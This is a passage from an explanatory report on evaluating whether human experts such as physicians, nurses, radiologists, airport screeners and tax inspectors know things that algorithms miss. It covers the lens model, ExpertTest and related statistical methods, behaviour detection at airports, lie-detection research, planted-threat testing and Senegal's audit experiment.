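G is high if the physician weights the cues roughly according to how well they predict survival. Rs is low if the physician is inconsistent or responds to things that are not on the list. C is positive if, for example, the physician is gloomier about some patients than the listed cues would suggest, and those patients also tend to die sooner than the cues would suggest. The physician is then responding to something useful that the formulas leave out.

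With the values in the table, the first part of the equation is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50. If C is 0, the physician's achievement is 0.50. If C is 0.3, the second part adds 0.3 × 0.60 × 0.71 = 0.13, which raises achievement to 0.63.

The formula for the outcome has an achievement of 0.70, so it beats the physician whether C is 0 or 0.3. But if C is 0.3, a hospital that discarded the physician's opinion would predict outcomes less well than it could. Adding the opinion to the formula as another variable would raise the correlation with the outcome from 0.70 to √(0.49 + 0.3² × 0.51), or 0.73. If C is 0, adding it would not raise the correlation.

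A hospital could also replace the physician with the formula for the physician's judgments, a method psychologists call bootstrapping. The formula applies the physician's weights with perfect consistency but loses whatever C contributed, so its achievement is G × Re, which is 0.63 here. In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) pooled lens model studies and found that such formulas did better than the judges they were modeled on. In most of that research, judges lost more through inconsistency than they gained from cues outside the formula.

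The equation can also show which part of a judgment goes wrong. According to *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements*, nurses assessed risk less accurately with physically simulated patients than with written cases. They were equally consistent in both, but G was lower with the simulations, so they used the vital signs less well.

A positive C is weak evidence of private information, though, because both formulas are linear. The nurses Militello interviewed became much more concerned when a bowel sign and a sign of infection appeared together. A nurse who followed that rule could have a positive C even if both signs were in the chart, because a formula that only adds up signs cannot represent their combination.

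### Two experts with the same error

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, start from a simpler example. Suppose that

Y = X + U + noise

where Y is how ill a patient will become, X is what the records show and U is something that only the expert can see. A model predicts Y from X as well as anyone could. The expert sees both X and U but uses them crudely, registering only whether each is above or below zero, and adds some random error.

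In their simulation, the model's mean squared error (the average of its squared mistakes) was 1.33 and the expert's was 2.67. Rescaling the expert's forecasts to fit the outcomes as well as possible reduced her error only to 1.92. The model is more accurate by any ordinary comparison, although it has no access to U.

A second expert might ignore U and respond only to X, with the same crudeness and random error. With the distributions that Alur and colleagues chose, this expert's mean squared error is also 2.67. A hospital that looked only at accuracy could not tell the two experts apart, even though only the first could improve the model's predictions.

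### Swapping decisions between matched patients

Alur and colleagues designed ExpertTest to tell such experts apart. It starts from the assumption that the expert has no private information. If that is true, then among patients with the same recorded features, the expert's decisions are unrelated to the outcomes, and exchanging the decisions of two such patients should make no systematic difference to the number of errors. The procedure has four steps:

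1. Pair up patients whose recorded features are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the expert's errors across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair, swap the two patients' decisions if it lands heads, and count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, and work out how often the swapped decisions do at least as well as the real ones, counting a tie as half.

The resulting share is a p-value, roughly the probability that an expert without private information would have done this well by luck.

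The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. A physician decided whether to admit each patient. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted sending a patient home as an error if the patient died or came back with bleeding within 30 days.

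Physicians can use the Glasgow-Blatchford score for this decision. It adds up points for blood urea nitrogen, haemoglobin (scored differently for men and women), blood pressure, pulse, heart failure, liver disease, black stools and fainting. According to guidelines, patients with a score of 0 or 1 can safely go home.

| Rule for admitting patients | Admitted | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
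|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's decision | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 99% | 19% | 53% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% | 66% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

The score is arguably more accurate than the physicians, but only if one accepts a few more missed cases. At the physicians' sensitivity of 99%, the score would have identified fewer of the patients who could safely go home.

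The smallest version of the test used 100 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine features. In 94 pairs, swapping the two patients' decisions would not change the number of errors, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. In five pairs, the physician had admitted the patient who did badly and sent home the one who did well, so a swap would add two errors. In the remaining pair, the physician had done the opposite, so a swap would remove two errors.

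Six coin tosses have 64 equally likely results. Only one gives fewer errors than the real decisions: swapping the pair the physician got wrong and leaving the other five alone. Six results give a tie, either because no pair is swapped or because the wrong pair is swapped along with exactly one of the other five. Counting ties as half gives (1 + 3) ÷ 64 = 0.0625. Alur and colleagues reported 0.061 because they generated 1,000 random sets of swaps instead of listing all 64.

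| Pairs | Swaps that add errors | Swaps that remove errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

With 1,000 pairs, all still identical on the nine features, 44 pairs were informative, and the physicians ordered the two patients correctly in 42 of them. This is strong evidence that the physicians used information outside the nine features. A model using only those features could not match them on these pairs, because it would have to give both patients in a pair the same prediction.

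### What the physicians may have known

The finding is weaker evidence of intuition than it may seem, because the nine features are a small part of what a hospital records. They exclude the patient's age. If older patients do worse and physicians are more likely to admit them, that alone could produce a positive result, and any hospital computer could also use age in this way. Alur and colleagues mention blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and are also missing from the score. A physician can learn about them by asking the patient, but sometimes they are already in the record.

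They also repeated the test with exact laboratory values instead of the score's broad bands, and the physicians still passed. This rules out the possibility that the physicians were only reading the same nine features more precisely, though the repeated test didn't add any new features.

A positive result shows only that experts know something beyond the features included in the test. When the test is used to evaluate an AI system, those features should include everything the system will receive. Otherwise, the result might be positive because a nurse knows things that a short score omits, even if the system would find all of them in the full chart.

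The study's outcome measure also favours the physicians somewhat. If a patient went home and the bleeding stopped by itself, the physician counted as right, even if a specialist would have treated the same bleeding in hospital. The physician also counted as right if the patient later went to a hospital outside the group. Alur and colleagues reply that a specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decides on treatment, and that they could see most return visits. With 42 pairs against 2, a handful of such patients would not change the conclusion, but the records cannot show how many there were.

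Although the test does not identify the cue, the pairs in which the physician made the right distinction would be a good place to start looking for it. Researchers could read the notes for those 42 pairs and check whether the admitted patients were older, took blood thinners or had something else in common. If the notes show no such difference, an interviewer could ask the physicians about recent pairs of the same kind.

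### When the test finds nothing

A negative result may mean that the expert has no private information, or that there were too few informative pairs to detect it. Alur and colleagues simulated an expert judging pairs that each had one positive and one negative case. With 150 pairs, the test had an 80% chance of detecting an expert who got 60% of them right. With 25 pairs, the expert had to get about 75% right for the test to have the same chance of detection.

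Real data contain far fewer informative pairs than that. Suppose 4% of the 2,000 infants in a ward have an infection, and an evaluator matches the infants into 1,000 pairs. At most 80 pairs can contain one ill infant and one well one. If the evaluator has only the nurse's phone calls, such a pair is informative only when she called about one infant and not the other. This is another reason to collect ratings from 0 to 100. The nurse will rarely give two infants the same number, so almost every pair with one ill infant and one well one becomes informative.

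More recorded features make matching harder. In Alur and colleagues' analysis, the distance between paired patients shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/*d*), where *n* is the number of patients and *d* is the number of features. With nine features, halving the distance could therefore take 2⁹ (512) times as many patients. An evaluator will practically never find two photographs or two pages of notes that match.

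Poor matches can also produce a false positive. If two infants' temperatures differ by a fifth of a degree and the nurse calls about the colder one, she may be using only the temperature in the chart. Small effects like this add up over many pairs. If imperfect matching makes the correct odds of a swap 50.1 to 49.9 instead of even in each of 100 pairs, the chance of wrongly crediting the expert with private information rises, in the worst case, by almost ten percentage points.

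### Groups that a set of models cannot separate

An evaluator can avoid the matching problem by asking for less. Instead of looking for patients with identical records, it is enough to find groups of patients that no model of a certain kind can tell apart. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, developed a method based on this idea. The evaluator first chooses a class of feasible models, such as all small decision trees or all the systems a hospital could buy. A group of patients S is indistinguishable for that class if, for every model *f* in it,

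|Cov(*f*(X), Y | patient in S)| ≤ α

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together, and α is a small tolerance. In plain terms, once the evaluator knows that a patient is in the group, none of the models gives much further help in predicting the outcome. The evaluator divides all the patients into such groups and checks whether the expert's judgment predicts the outcome within each one.

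The method also measures how much the expert adds. Within a group, a simple formula based on the expert's judgment has a lower mean squared error than the best model in the class, by at least 4 × Cov(Y, judgment)² − 2α. Suppose half the patients in a group are ill and no model can separate them. The best model gives everyone a 50% chance, for an error of 0.25. If an expert calls half of them ill and is right about 70% of the group, the covariance is 0.10, so her judgment should reduce the error by at least 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. Calculating the error directly gives 0.21, which is 0.04 lower.

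The idea comes from *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020), which describes a population where half the people are certain to have some outcome and the rest are certain not to, but no practical computation can tell which are which. A model that gives everyone a 50% chance is then as good as any practical model can be. A person with a different source of information could still do better.

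Alur, Raghavan and Shah tried the method on 500 chest X-rays, using eight models from the leaderboard of a public competition. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. The researchers used the majority vote of five radiologists as the reference standard and compared the models with three other radiologists. Overall, the radiologists and the models did about equally well. But all eight models predicted atelectasis for 148 patients (29.6% of the total), and the radiologists could partly distinguish between these patients where the models could not.

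| | Patients with atelectasis correctly identified | Patients without it correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| All eight models | 100% | 0% |
| Radiologist 1 | 84.0% | 42.9% |
| Radiologist 2 | 72.6% | 47.6% |
| Radiologist 3 | 93.4% | 19.0% |

The researchers conclude that the radiologists outperformed every model in this group, based on the correlation between each reader's answers and the truth. That correlation is zero for a model that says yes to everyone. The percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had atelectasis. Of the 42 who did not, the first radiologist correctly cleared 18 and the second cleared 20, but they missed 17 and 29 actual cases. The radiologists had real information about these patients, but compared with saying yes to everyone, following the first radiologist's verdicts would have produced one fewer error, and following the second's would have produced nine more.

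The radiologists saw only the X-ray, which the models also received, so this was not private information in this report's sense either. The radiologists used something in the image that these eight models either did not detect or did not preserve in their yes-or-no answers. A better model might detect it. Since other radiologists set the standard, part of what looks like information about the lung may be a habit that radiologists share.

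A second experiment used photographs of groups who had attempted an escape room, a puzzle game. Volunteers guessed which groups had succeeded in getting out. The models received 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages, and the class of models included every decision tree up to five levels deep. The model was right 72.2% of the time, and the best set of volunteers 67.3%. Yet within every set of photographs that the trees could not separate, the volunteers' guesses still predicted success. These volunteers had seen at most twelve labelled examples, so people don't need much expertise to have information that the model lacks. They may only need to see the photograph itself when the model receives a list of features.

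Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, returned to the bleeding patients with the same method. Matching on the nine features had split 2,893 patients into 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. Using decision trees up to three levels deep as the class of models produced just seven groups. Among 724 patients set aside for testing, the physicians' decisions still predicted outcomes within groups.

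Using those decisions in every group only reduced the mean squared error of the predictions from 0.144 to 0.136, which could easily be chance. The researchers then considered policies that, for each group, admitted everyone, sent everyone home or left the decision to the physician. One such policy left the decision to the physician in a single group and automated 86% of decisions. It would have admitted 53.6% of the patients who could safely go home, compared with the physicians' 77.0%, and 97.4% of those who did badly. Guidelines call for admitting at least 99% of the latter, so a hospital could not adopt the policy as it stands. The researchers also compared all 2,187 possible policies on the same 724 patients, so the results for the best ones are probably too optimistic.

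### Information that changes no decision

A hospital that finds its experts know something the data lack still has to decide whether collecting that information is worth a nurse's time. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) argues that the information is worth collecting only if it can change what someone does.

Suppose that treating an ill infant is worth 5 points, leaving a well one alone is worth 1, and either mistake is worth 0. It is then best to treat whenever the chance of infection is above one in six. A model gives one infant a 40% chance of infection. If the nurse is worried, the chance rises to 60%, and if she is calm, it falls to 35%. Her opinion carries information, but the infant should get antibiotics in either case, so asking her doesn't improve the decision.

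For another infant, the model's estimate is 10%, which means no treatment. There is a one in five chance that the nurse is worried, which would raise the estimate to 30%. Otherwise it drops to 5%. At 30%, treating is worth 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 points and not treating is worth 0.7, so switching to treatment gains 0.8 points. If she is not worried, the decision stays the same. Asking her is therefore worth 0.8 ÷ 5 = 0.16 points on average.

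Shah and colleagues call this quantity boundary regret, the expected loss from sticking with the model's choice after hearing the expert. They give a computer-checked proof that it equals the value of consulting the expert whenever there is a fixed list of possible actions.

The same reasoning applies to the 148 patients whom all eight models had marked as having atelectasis. The first radiologist cleared 35 of them, and 17 of those 35 had it. A hospital that acts on any chance above one in six would act on all 148 whatever she said, but one that acts only above one in two would not act on the 35 she cleared. Her verdict would only narrowly change that decision, because 17 of 35 is just under half.

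Shah and colleagues tested how often this happens with an older image model and five radiologists, who each read 500 chest X-rays for five conditions. For each of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition, they measured how much the radiologist's readings improved the model's predictions and how much they improved decisions. When a false alarm and a miss were equally bad, readings that improved predictions more also tended to improve decisions more, with an average correlation of 0.48. When a miss was five times as bad as a false alarm, the correlation was about zero (−0.05). When a false alarm was five times as bad as a miss, the readings did not improve decisions in 18 of the 25 combinations, although the readings and the model's predictions were unchanged.

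This also affects which cases to send to an expert. When both kinds of error were equally bad and radiologists could review only a tenth of the images, choosing images by boundary regret improved decisions more than twice as much as choosing at random. It also did better than choosing the images on which the model's decision was closest to changing, because the radiologist is unlikely to help with some of those.

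The calculation requires someone to state how bad each kind of error is, which hospitals rarely do. An evaluator can still repeat the calculation for a range of plausible values. If a nurse's information changes no decision anywhere in that range, a system without that information may be good enough.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) addresses the reverse question of what an AI system adds to a clinician's judgment. It shows that a system's accuracy on its own can be a poor guide to how much it adds. When a hospital is choosing between two systems, the developer of the more accurate one may have improved it only on information that the clinician already has. A less accurate system that draws on laboratory trends she cannot follow may help her more.

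### When the expert's decision changes the outcome

ExpertTest assumes that the expert's judgment does not affect the outcome, but Darlene's did. Suppose another infant had a chart that matched Melissa's and stayed well. Melissa recovered too, so comparing which of the two became critically ill would not reveal Darlene's skill. If she saved enough infants in this way, the test could fail to detect her skill at all. If the outcome were blood culture results, selective labels would instead exaggerate her skill.

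*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted the test to decisions meant to change outcomes. It studied advisers at Georgia State University who met students regularly and had software that flagged those at risk. In one case, a student had a medical condition that the software could not detect and that made walking long distances hard, so the adviser found a timetable with classrooms close together.

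The researchers paired students with similar records, swapped the pair's data on whether an adviser had taken a certain action, and checked whether this weakened the link between the action and the students' later results. They tested 20 kinds of action in 3,507 meetings with 424 students, and five kinds passed the test. Helping to develop a degree plan was associated with high grades, and recommending a schedule was associated with staying enrolled. Correcting a schedule, discussing problems with progress and telling a student to make an appointment were all associated with lower grades.

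Advisers probably spend more time on students in trouble, which could explain the lower grades even if the advice was good, but the data alone cannot rule out bad advice. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of features, actions and outcomes can never establish that an expert targeted help well, because the same records could arise whether or not she did. Students who plan to return next term are also more likely to ask for a schedule, which would make schedule advice look effective even if it did nothing.

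The researchers also read the advisers' notes on their meetings, which mentioned money problems, career plans and personal circumstances. The software had none of this information. This is decent evidence that advisers use such information, but not that using it improved the results.

Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of the advisers' actions were potentially "expertly targeted". That figure is generous because it counts every action of the five kinds that passed, when the test shows only that some of them were related to something outside the records. The records used for matching also described students only as they were at enrollment, so an adviser who simply reacted to last term's grades, which the university had, could have passed the test. But the test has little power for rare actions, so some kinds that failed may have been well targeted too.

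For some decisions, a hospital has the cleaner option of recording the nurse's rating before anyone acts on it and using an outcome that treatment cannot change, such as whether an infection was already present. This requires testing at least a random sample of the infants nobody is worried about.

### Images, text and language models

For images and text, researchers have mostly replaced matching with trained models. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, train one model to predict the outcome from the AI system's output alone, and another from that output together with the expert's judgment. They then compare how well someone would do by acting on each model's predictions. The difference is the value the expert adds. An evaluator can swap the two roles to measure what the AI system adds to the expert.

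The expert's contribution can be text as well as a number. A language model can process a radiologist's full report, which may contain a doubt that a yes or no would leave out. Guo and colleagues applied their framework to chest X-rays and to spotting deepfake videos. In an experiment with online volunteers, they also found that people improved more with an AI model that had more information to add to their own. *ComplLLM* (2026) fine-tunes language models to find such complementary signals.

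These methods lack the main strength of ExpertTest, which is that no model can separate two patients with identical records. A better model might separate images that the trained model cannot. If the model performs poorly on X-rays, the radiologist's report will appear to add a great deal, even though much of that information may be plainly visible in the image. The evaluator therefore needs the strongest model available, as in a bedside comparison.

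An evaluator can check a current multimodal system more simply, without new theory. Alur and colleagues point out that ExpertTest also works if the only "feature" is one model's prediction. The evaluator can give the system everything in the infants' records, pair infants to whom it assigns the same chance of infection, and swap the nurses' ratings within each pair. Matching infants on a single number is easy, even when their records contain photographs and pages of notes. Mount Sinai's comparison with triage nurses needed the same test.

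A positive result would show that nurses know something the system is missing, but not whether that information is in the chart. To find out, the evaluator can repeat the test with ratings from nurses who see only the chart. If the second result is negative, and there were enough pairs to detect an effect as large as the bedside nurses', the missing information is probably something nurses notice at the bedside.

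## Security screening and fraud: planted threats and randomised audits

An airport that lets a knife through or an insurer that pays a false claim may never learn of the mistake, unlike a hospital that misses an infected infant. Targets are also so rare that a screener can work for years without meeting one. Offenders adapt too, and a smuggler who learns which cues inspectors use will stop showing them. Security and fraud work therefore often fails to meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition, which are regular cues and prompt feedback. Evaluators can't wait for outcomes to emerge either, so they obtain them by planting threats or auditing files at random.

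### Watching passengers for bad intent

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) spent about $900 million from 2007 to 2012 on a programme called SPOT, in which officers watched airport passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception. *Aviation Security* (2013), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how it worked. Two officers observed the queue, chatted with passengers and added up points for suspicious behaviour, taking less than 30 seconds for an average passenger. Anyone above a threshold got a pat-down and a bag search while the officers kept watching. If the passenger's points then passed a higher threshold, or the officers found something such as a false passport, they called the police.

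The officers' training set out 94 cues in writing, but applying them took judgment. Of 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that different officers could interpret certain behaviours differently. Over two years, individual officers' referral rates ranged from 0 to 26 passengers per 160 hours worked, and the airport explained more of this variation than any other factor GAO examined. At least 76 of 2,199 officers had no part in any referral. A cue can still be useful when the people applying it disagree. Gandomkar's radiologists disagreed a good deal about mammograms and could still detect cancer, but in that study the researchers could check their accuracy because they knew which women had cancer.

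At the 49 airports GAO analysed, TSA officers referred about 61,000 passengers in two years and passed about 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365 for reasons including outstanding warrants, suspected drugs and undeclared currency. TSA officials said they rarely, if ever, learned how other agencies' investigations ended, so they could not say whether any referral had led to a terrorist. Even a reliable link between behaviour and these arrests would not show whether any had. In 2008, the JASON group, which advises the Department of Defense on science, objected to counting finding drug smugglers as success in identifying terrorists.

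A validation study commissioned by the Department of Homeland Security found that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the outcome measured. But the officers knew which passengers they had chosen at random, and may have searched them less carefully. At one airport, they made their supposedly random selections by calling out whatever number came to mind, such as "seven", and stopping the seventh passenger.

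GAO also found a subtler flaw in the arrest figures, which is that the points that lead to a search also count towards calling the police. Suppose an officer needs 4 points to search a passenger and 6 to call the police (the real thresholds are secret). A passenger chosen for behaviour needs only 2 more points during the search, while one chosen at random may need all 6. If both have an outstanding warrant and fidget a little during the search, only the first meets a police officer who might look up the warrant. The arrests fit this explanation. Every randomly chosen passenger whom the police arrested had false documents or a seriously prohibited item, which a search can reveal. Most arrests of passengers chosen for behaviour were for other reasons, such as warrants or public intoxication.

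A small 2010 study in another country used a better comparison. Its first phase seemed to favour behaviour detection, because security officials followed up more of the passengers chosen for their behaviour than of those chosen at random. In the second phase, the researchers compared the passengers chosen for their behaviour with others who physically resembled them, and the difference disappeared. They concluded that the officers had mostly been profiling people by appearance.

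TSA later cut its list to 36 indicators, including how a person swallows and how wide their eyes are open, and cited 178 sources to support them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found usable evidence in three of those sources, covering eight indicators. Most of the other sources were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations by police and industry groups, or screenshots of medical websites.

The Department of Homeland Security disputed GAO's 2013 findings. GAO had judged the data on the indicators too unreliable to show whether the officers had any skill. That is a fair reading of SPOT's own records, but laboratory research on lying gives good reason to expect little from such a programme.

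### Lies and the limits of looking

In a typical laboratory experiment on lie detection, judges decide whether strangers are lying or telling the truth. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths. The average d′ was 0.24, about a quarter of what radiologists achieve after viewing a mammogram for half a second.

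Experts, including police officers, customs officials, psychiatrists and auditors, did no better than other people. In the 20 comparisons where both groups judged the same statements, the difference was close to zero and slightly favoured the non-experts. Across the literature as a whole, experts were somewhat more suspicious, but suspicion only lowers the threshold for calling a statement a lie.

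Judges who watched silent video, the laboratory condition closest to watching a queue, did worst. They were right 50.5% of the time, compared with about 54% for judges who could both see and hear the speaker. Even judges who only read a transcript did better than those who watched silent video.

These percentages come mostly from tests in which half the statements were lies, a design that *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines. The proportion of lies at a border is presumably far lower. If 10 of 1,000 travellers are lying and an officer has the average judge's hit and false-alarm rates, the officer would catch about 5 liars and accuse about 380 honest people.

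Judges may detect lies poorly because they look for the wrong cues, or because there are hardly any good cues to find. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested both explanations using the lens model. The judges' use of behavioural cues very closely matched how those cues actually related to lying, so G in the lens model equation was high. Their accuracy was limited by a low Re, which means that the behaviour itself predicts lying poorly. The judges also used better cues than the ones they named. People commonly say that liars avoid eye contact, but eye contact was only weakly related to whom they actually judged to be lying.

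So judges of lies do have tacit knowledge, in a sense, but it hardly helps them. Training officers to use the right cues can't help much if they mostly do so already. An AI system that observes only the same behaviour faces the same limit on accuracy, unless it can detect signals that people miss. Interviewers can improve more because they can create cues. GAO's 2013 review mentions promising results from asking unexpected questions, which a truthful traveller can answer easily and a liar may not have prepared for.

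Some researchers have suggested that people detect lies well, but unconsciously. *Some Evidence for Unconscious Lie Detection*, published in 2014, reported an experiment in which viewers watched videos of people denying that they had stolen $100. Half of the people were lying. When asked, viewers could not tell which ones. But after seeing a suspect's face too briefly to notice it, they were quicker to sort words like "deceitful" if the suspect had lied, and words like "honest" if the suspect had told the truth.

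The Association for Psychological Science's *Response Times Do Not Imply Accurate Unconscious Lie Detection* describes a reanalysis of the data by Volker Franz and Ulrike von Luxburg. They tried to classify the suspects by response time, but their accuracy stayed close to chance at every threshold. They compared this to guessing people's sex from their weight. Men weigh more on average, but the two groups overlap so much that weight alone is a poor guide to an individual's sex. The same caution applies to reaction times that seem to reveal a radiologist's hidden knowledge, and to an AI developer's report of a "significant difference" between liars' and truth-tellers' scores, so an evaluator should ask for the AUC.

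Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy in detecting lies. DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues (1997), in *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception*, combined 18 samples and found a correlation of 0.04 between judges' confidence and their accuracy.

The laboratory results are strong evidence against reading dishonesty from demeanour, but much weaker evidence about the rest of a customs officer's work. The judges in Bond and DePaulo's review assessed strangers in real time, without aids, from a brief encounter. A customs officer can also check a passport, notice an odd route and open a suitcase.

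### Planting a threat

By 2017, TSA had data on how well its checkpoint screening, baggage screening and explosives dogs worked, but GAO noted that TSA had none for behaviour detection. One likely reason is that a tester can hide a fake bomb in a suitcase but can't give an actor the intention to blow up an aircraft.

Airports test X-ray screeners with a method called threat image projection. Software inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener decides whether to stop the bag. A message then reveals the fake, whether or not the screener caught it. This measures each screener's hit rate and provides feedback the job otherwise lacks.

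Screeners can learn a lot from such practice, but some of what they learn is specific to the threats they practised on. Jason McCarley and colleagues (2004), in *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, had volunteers search X-ray images of bags for knives. The volunteers improved over several sessions, then got worse when the knives had unfamiliar shapes. Their eye movements indicated that they had become better at recognising a knife when they looked at one, but not at knowing where to look. An evaluator should therefore reserve some kinds of threat for the test that neither the screeners nor the AI system has seen.

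Mine clearance provides the best case of a bodily skill that experts could not fully explain. James Staszewski, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, studied a few operators who were unusually good at finding mines with very little metal in them. He recorded how they moved the detector and found that they traced where its tone started and stopped to build a mental outline of the buried object. In Army tests, soldiers with the standard training found only a small share of such mines, but after Staszewski turned the experts' technique into a course, soldiers found most of them. The testers had buried the dummy mines themselves, so they knew about every miss.

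Evidence about soldiers who "sense" a roadside bomb is thinner. *The New York Times* reported in 2009 on an Army study that gave about 800 service members various bomb-spotting tests. Those who had grown up hunting or in rough neighbourhoods did best. This suggests people can learn to notice when a scene is wrong, but people with those backgrounds may differ in other ways, and the study does not identify the cues they used.

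Planted threats may lack cues that real ones have. A stored image of a bomb appears in a random passenger's bag, so the bag's other contents and the passenger's behaviour are unrelated to it. A real bomber might pack dense objects around the device to hide it, book an odd itinerary or sweat in the queue. A screener who relies on such cues would get no credit in the test. Staszewski's dummy mines had the metal content of real ones, but a real mine may also lie under disturbed soil or beside a path that villagers have stopped using.

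Planted threats may also have cues that real threats lack. If the software leaves a faint edge around each inserted gun, an AI system trained on such images can learn to find the edge. An evaluator can check for this by inserting harmless objects, such as hairdryers, in the same way. If the system stops those bags too, it has probably learned to detect the insertion.

Covert testers carry dummy weapons through the checkpoint, which avoids the problem of the edge. They also come closer to a real adversary, because they can choose what to carry and where to hide it. In 2015, ABC News reported that such testers got mock explosives or weapons past TSA officers in 67 of 70 attempts. The testers may have known the procedures better than most attackers, and 70 attempts cannot show which layer of screening failed in each type of case. But projected images alone would not have revealed a failure to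 search someone properly after an alarm.

### Targets that almost never appear

People are more likely to miss something they can see perfectly well if it rarely appears. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Wolfe's group later found the same effect in newly trained airport screeners.

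Later experiments indicate that people miss more targets when targets are rare mostly because they raise their threshold for reporting one. Suppose a screener misses 7% of threats and wrongly stops 7% of harmless bags. That gives a d′, which measures how well the screener can tell threats from harmless bags, of about 2.95. If threats become rare and the screener starts to miss 30% of them while d′ stays the same, the screener will wrongly stop fewer than 1% of harmless bags.

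Detection may fall even further for extremely rare items. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs (2014) analysed data from a phone game in which players search bags at an airport. Players found 92% of items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. Players have less at stake than screeners, and probably less patience, so the exact figures may not apply at real checkpoints.

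A benchmark in which half the bags contain a threat tests screeners in a condition they never face at work. It also skews the comparison with an AI system, because screeners become reluctant to flag a bag after thousands of harmless ones, while a system with a fixed threshold should have about the same hit rate however rare threats are. If the two tie on the benchmark, the system would probably catch more at the checkpoint. The opposite can happen when a screener has to confirm the system's alarms, because after hundreds of false alarms the screener may dismiss a real one. An evaluator who wants to know how the two perform together has to test them as a pair on a long run of mostly harmless bags.

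Each image inserted by threat image projection makes threats less rare. Wolfe's group found that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback can restore people's willingness to report them. Airports may welcome this effect, but it means screeners' hit rates on projected threats apply only while projection is running.

### An AI scanner in the subway

Evolv Express, a walk-through scanner that uses AI to distinguish weapons from phones and keys, has been tested both with and without planted threats. In 2024, the New York Police Department tried it for a month at 20 subway stations. The 2,749 scans produced 118 false alarms and turned up 12 knives and no guns.

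These figures mean that 4.3% of scans gave a false alarm and about one alarm in eleven was for a knife. The trial could not show how many weapons the scanner missed, because police had no reason to search people who didn't set it off. Finding no guns might mean that nobody carried one, that people with guns saw the scanner and used another entrance, or that the scanner failed.

Testers with hidden weapons can settle part of this. In 2022, the BBC reported that an Evolv scanner had missed large knives on 42% of 24 walk-throughs in a private test at a US research centre. The sample is small, but it is better evidence about misses than the 2,749 subway scans. In November 2024, the Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of exaggerating what the scanner could detect, and the company settled without admitting wrongdoing. A newer version may do better. A city could find out by sending testers carrying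 several kinds of guns and knives through at random times among ordinary commuters.

### Tax inspectors against a risk score

An evaluator can't easily plant a tax fraud, but an audit usually uncovers some evidence. A tax authority can therefore have inspectors choose some firms and an algorithm choose others, audit them all and compare the findings. Senegal did this in its annual audit programme, with tax inspectors choosing half the firms and a transparent risk-scoring algorithm choosing the other half.

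In *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, a presentation of the project, Bachas (2018) pointed out that discretion lets inspectors use "soft" information but risks misjudgment, bias and corruption. Inspectors said they used private information, and the risk scores are consistent with this. For desk audits, which inspectors carry out from the office, the average score was 95 for firms chosen by the algorithm, 33 for firms chosen by inspectors and 25 for firms chosen at random, so by that measure the inspectors did little better than chance.

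Yet the inspectors chose better. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that audits selected by the algorithm were 17 percentage points less likely to be carried out than those selected by inspectors, and detected 47% less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. The data included tax returns, customs records, government payments to firms and other businesses' reports of the firms' sales (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026, *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*). Even a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately. The researchers attribute these results to the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the inherent limits of the data.

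Inspectors may, for instance, have heard that a firm runs a second warehouse or keeps two sets of books. But some of their advantage may also come from information in the records, such as firm size, which a formula could use too. In an earlier version of the study, *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022) found that inspectors chose larger firms, which can hide more money at the same rate of evasion. A test like ExpertTest, with firms matched on size and risk score, would separate these two sources of advantage.

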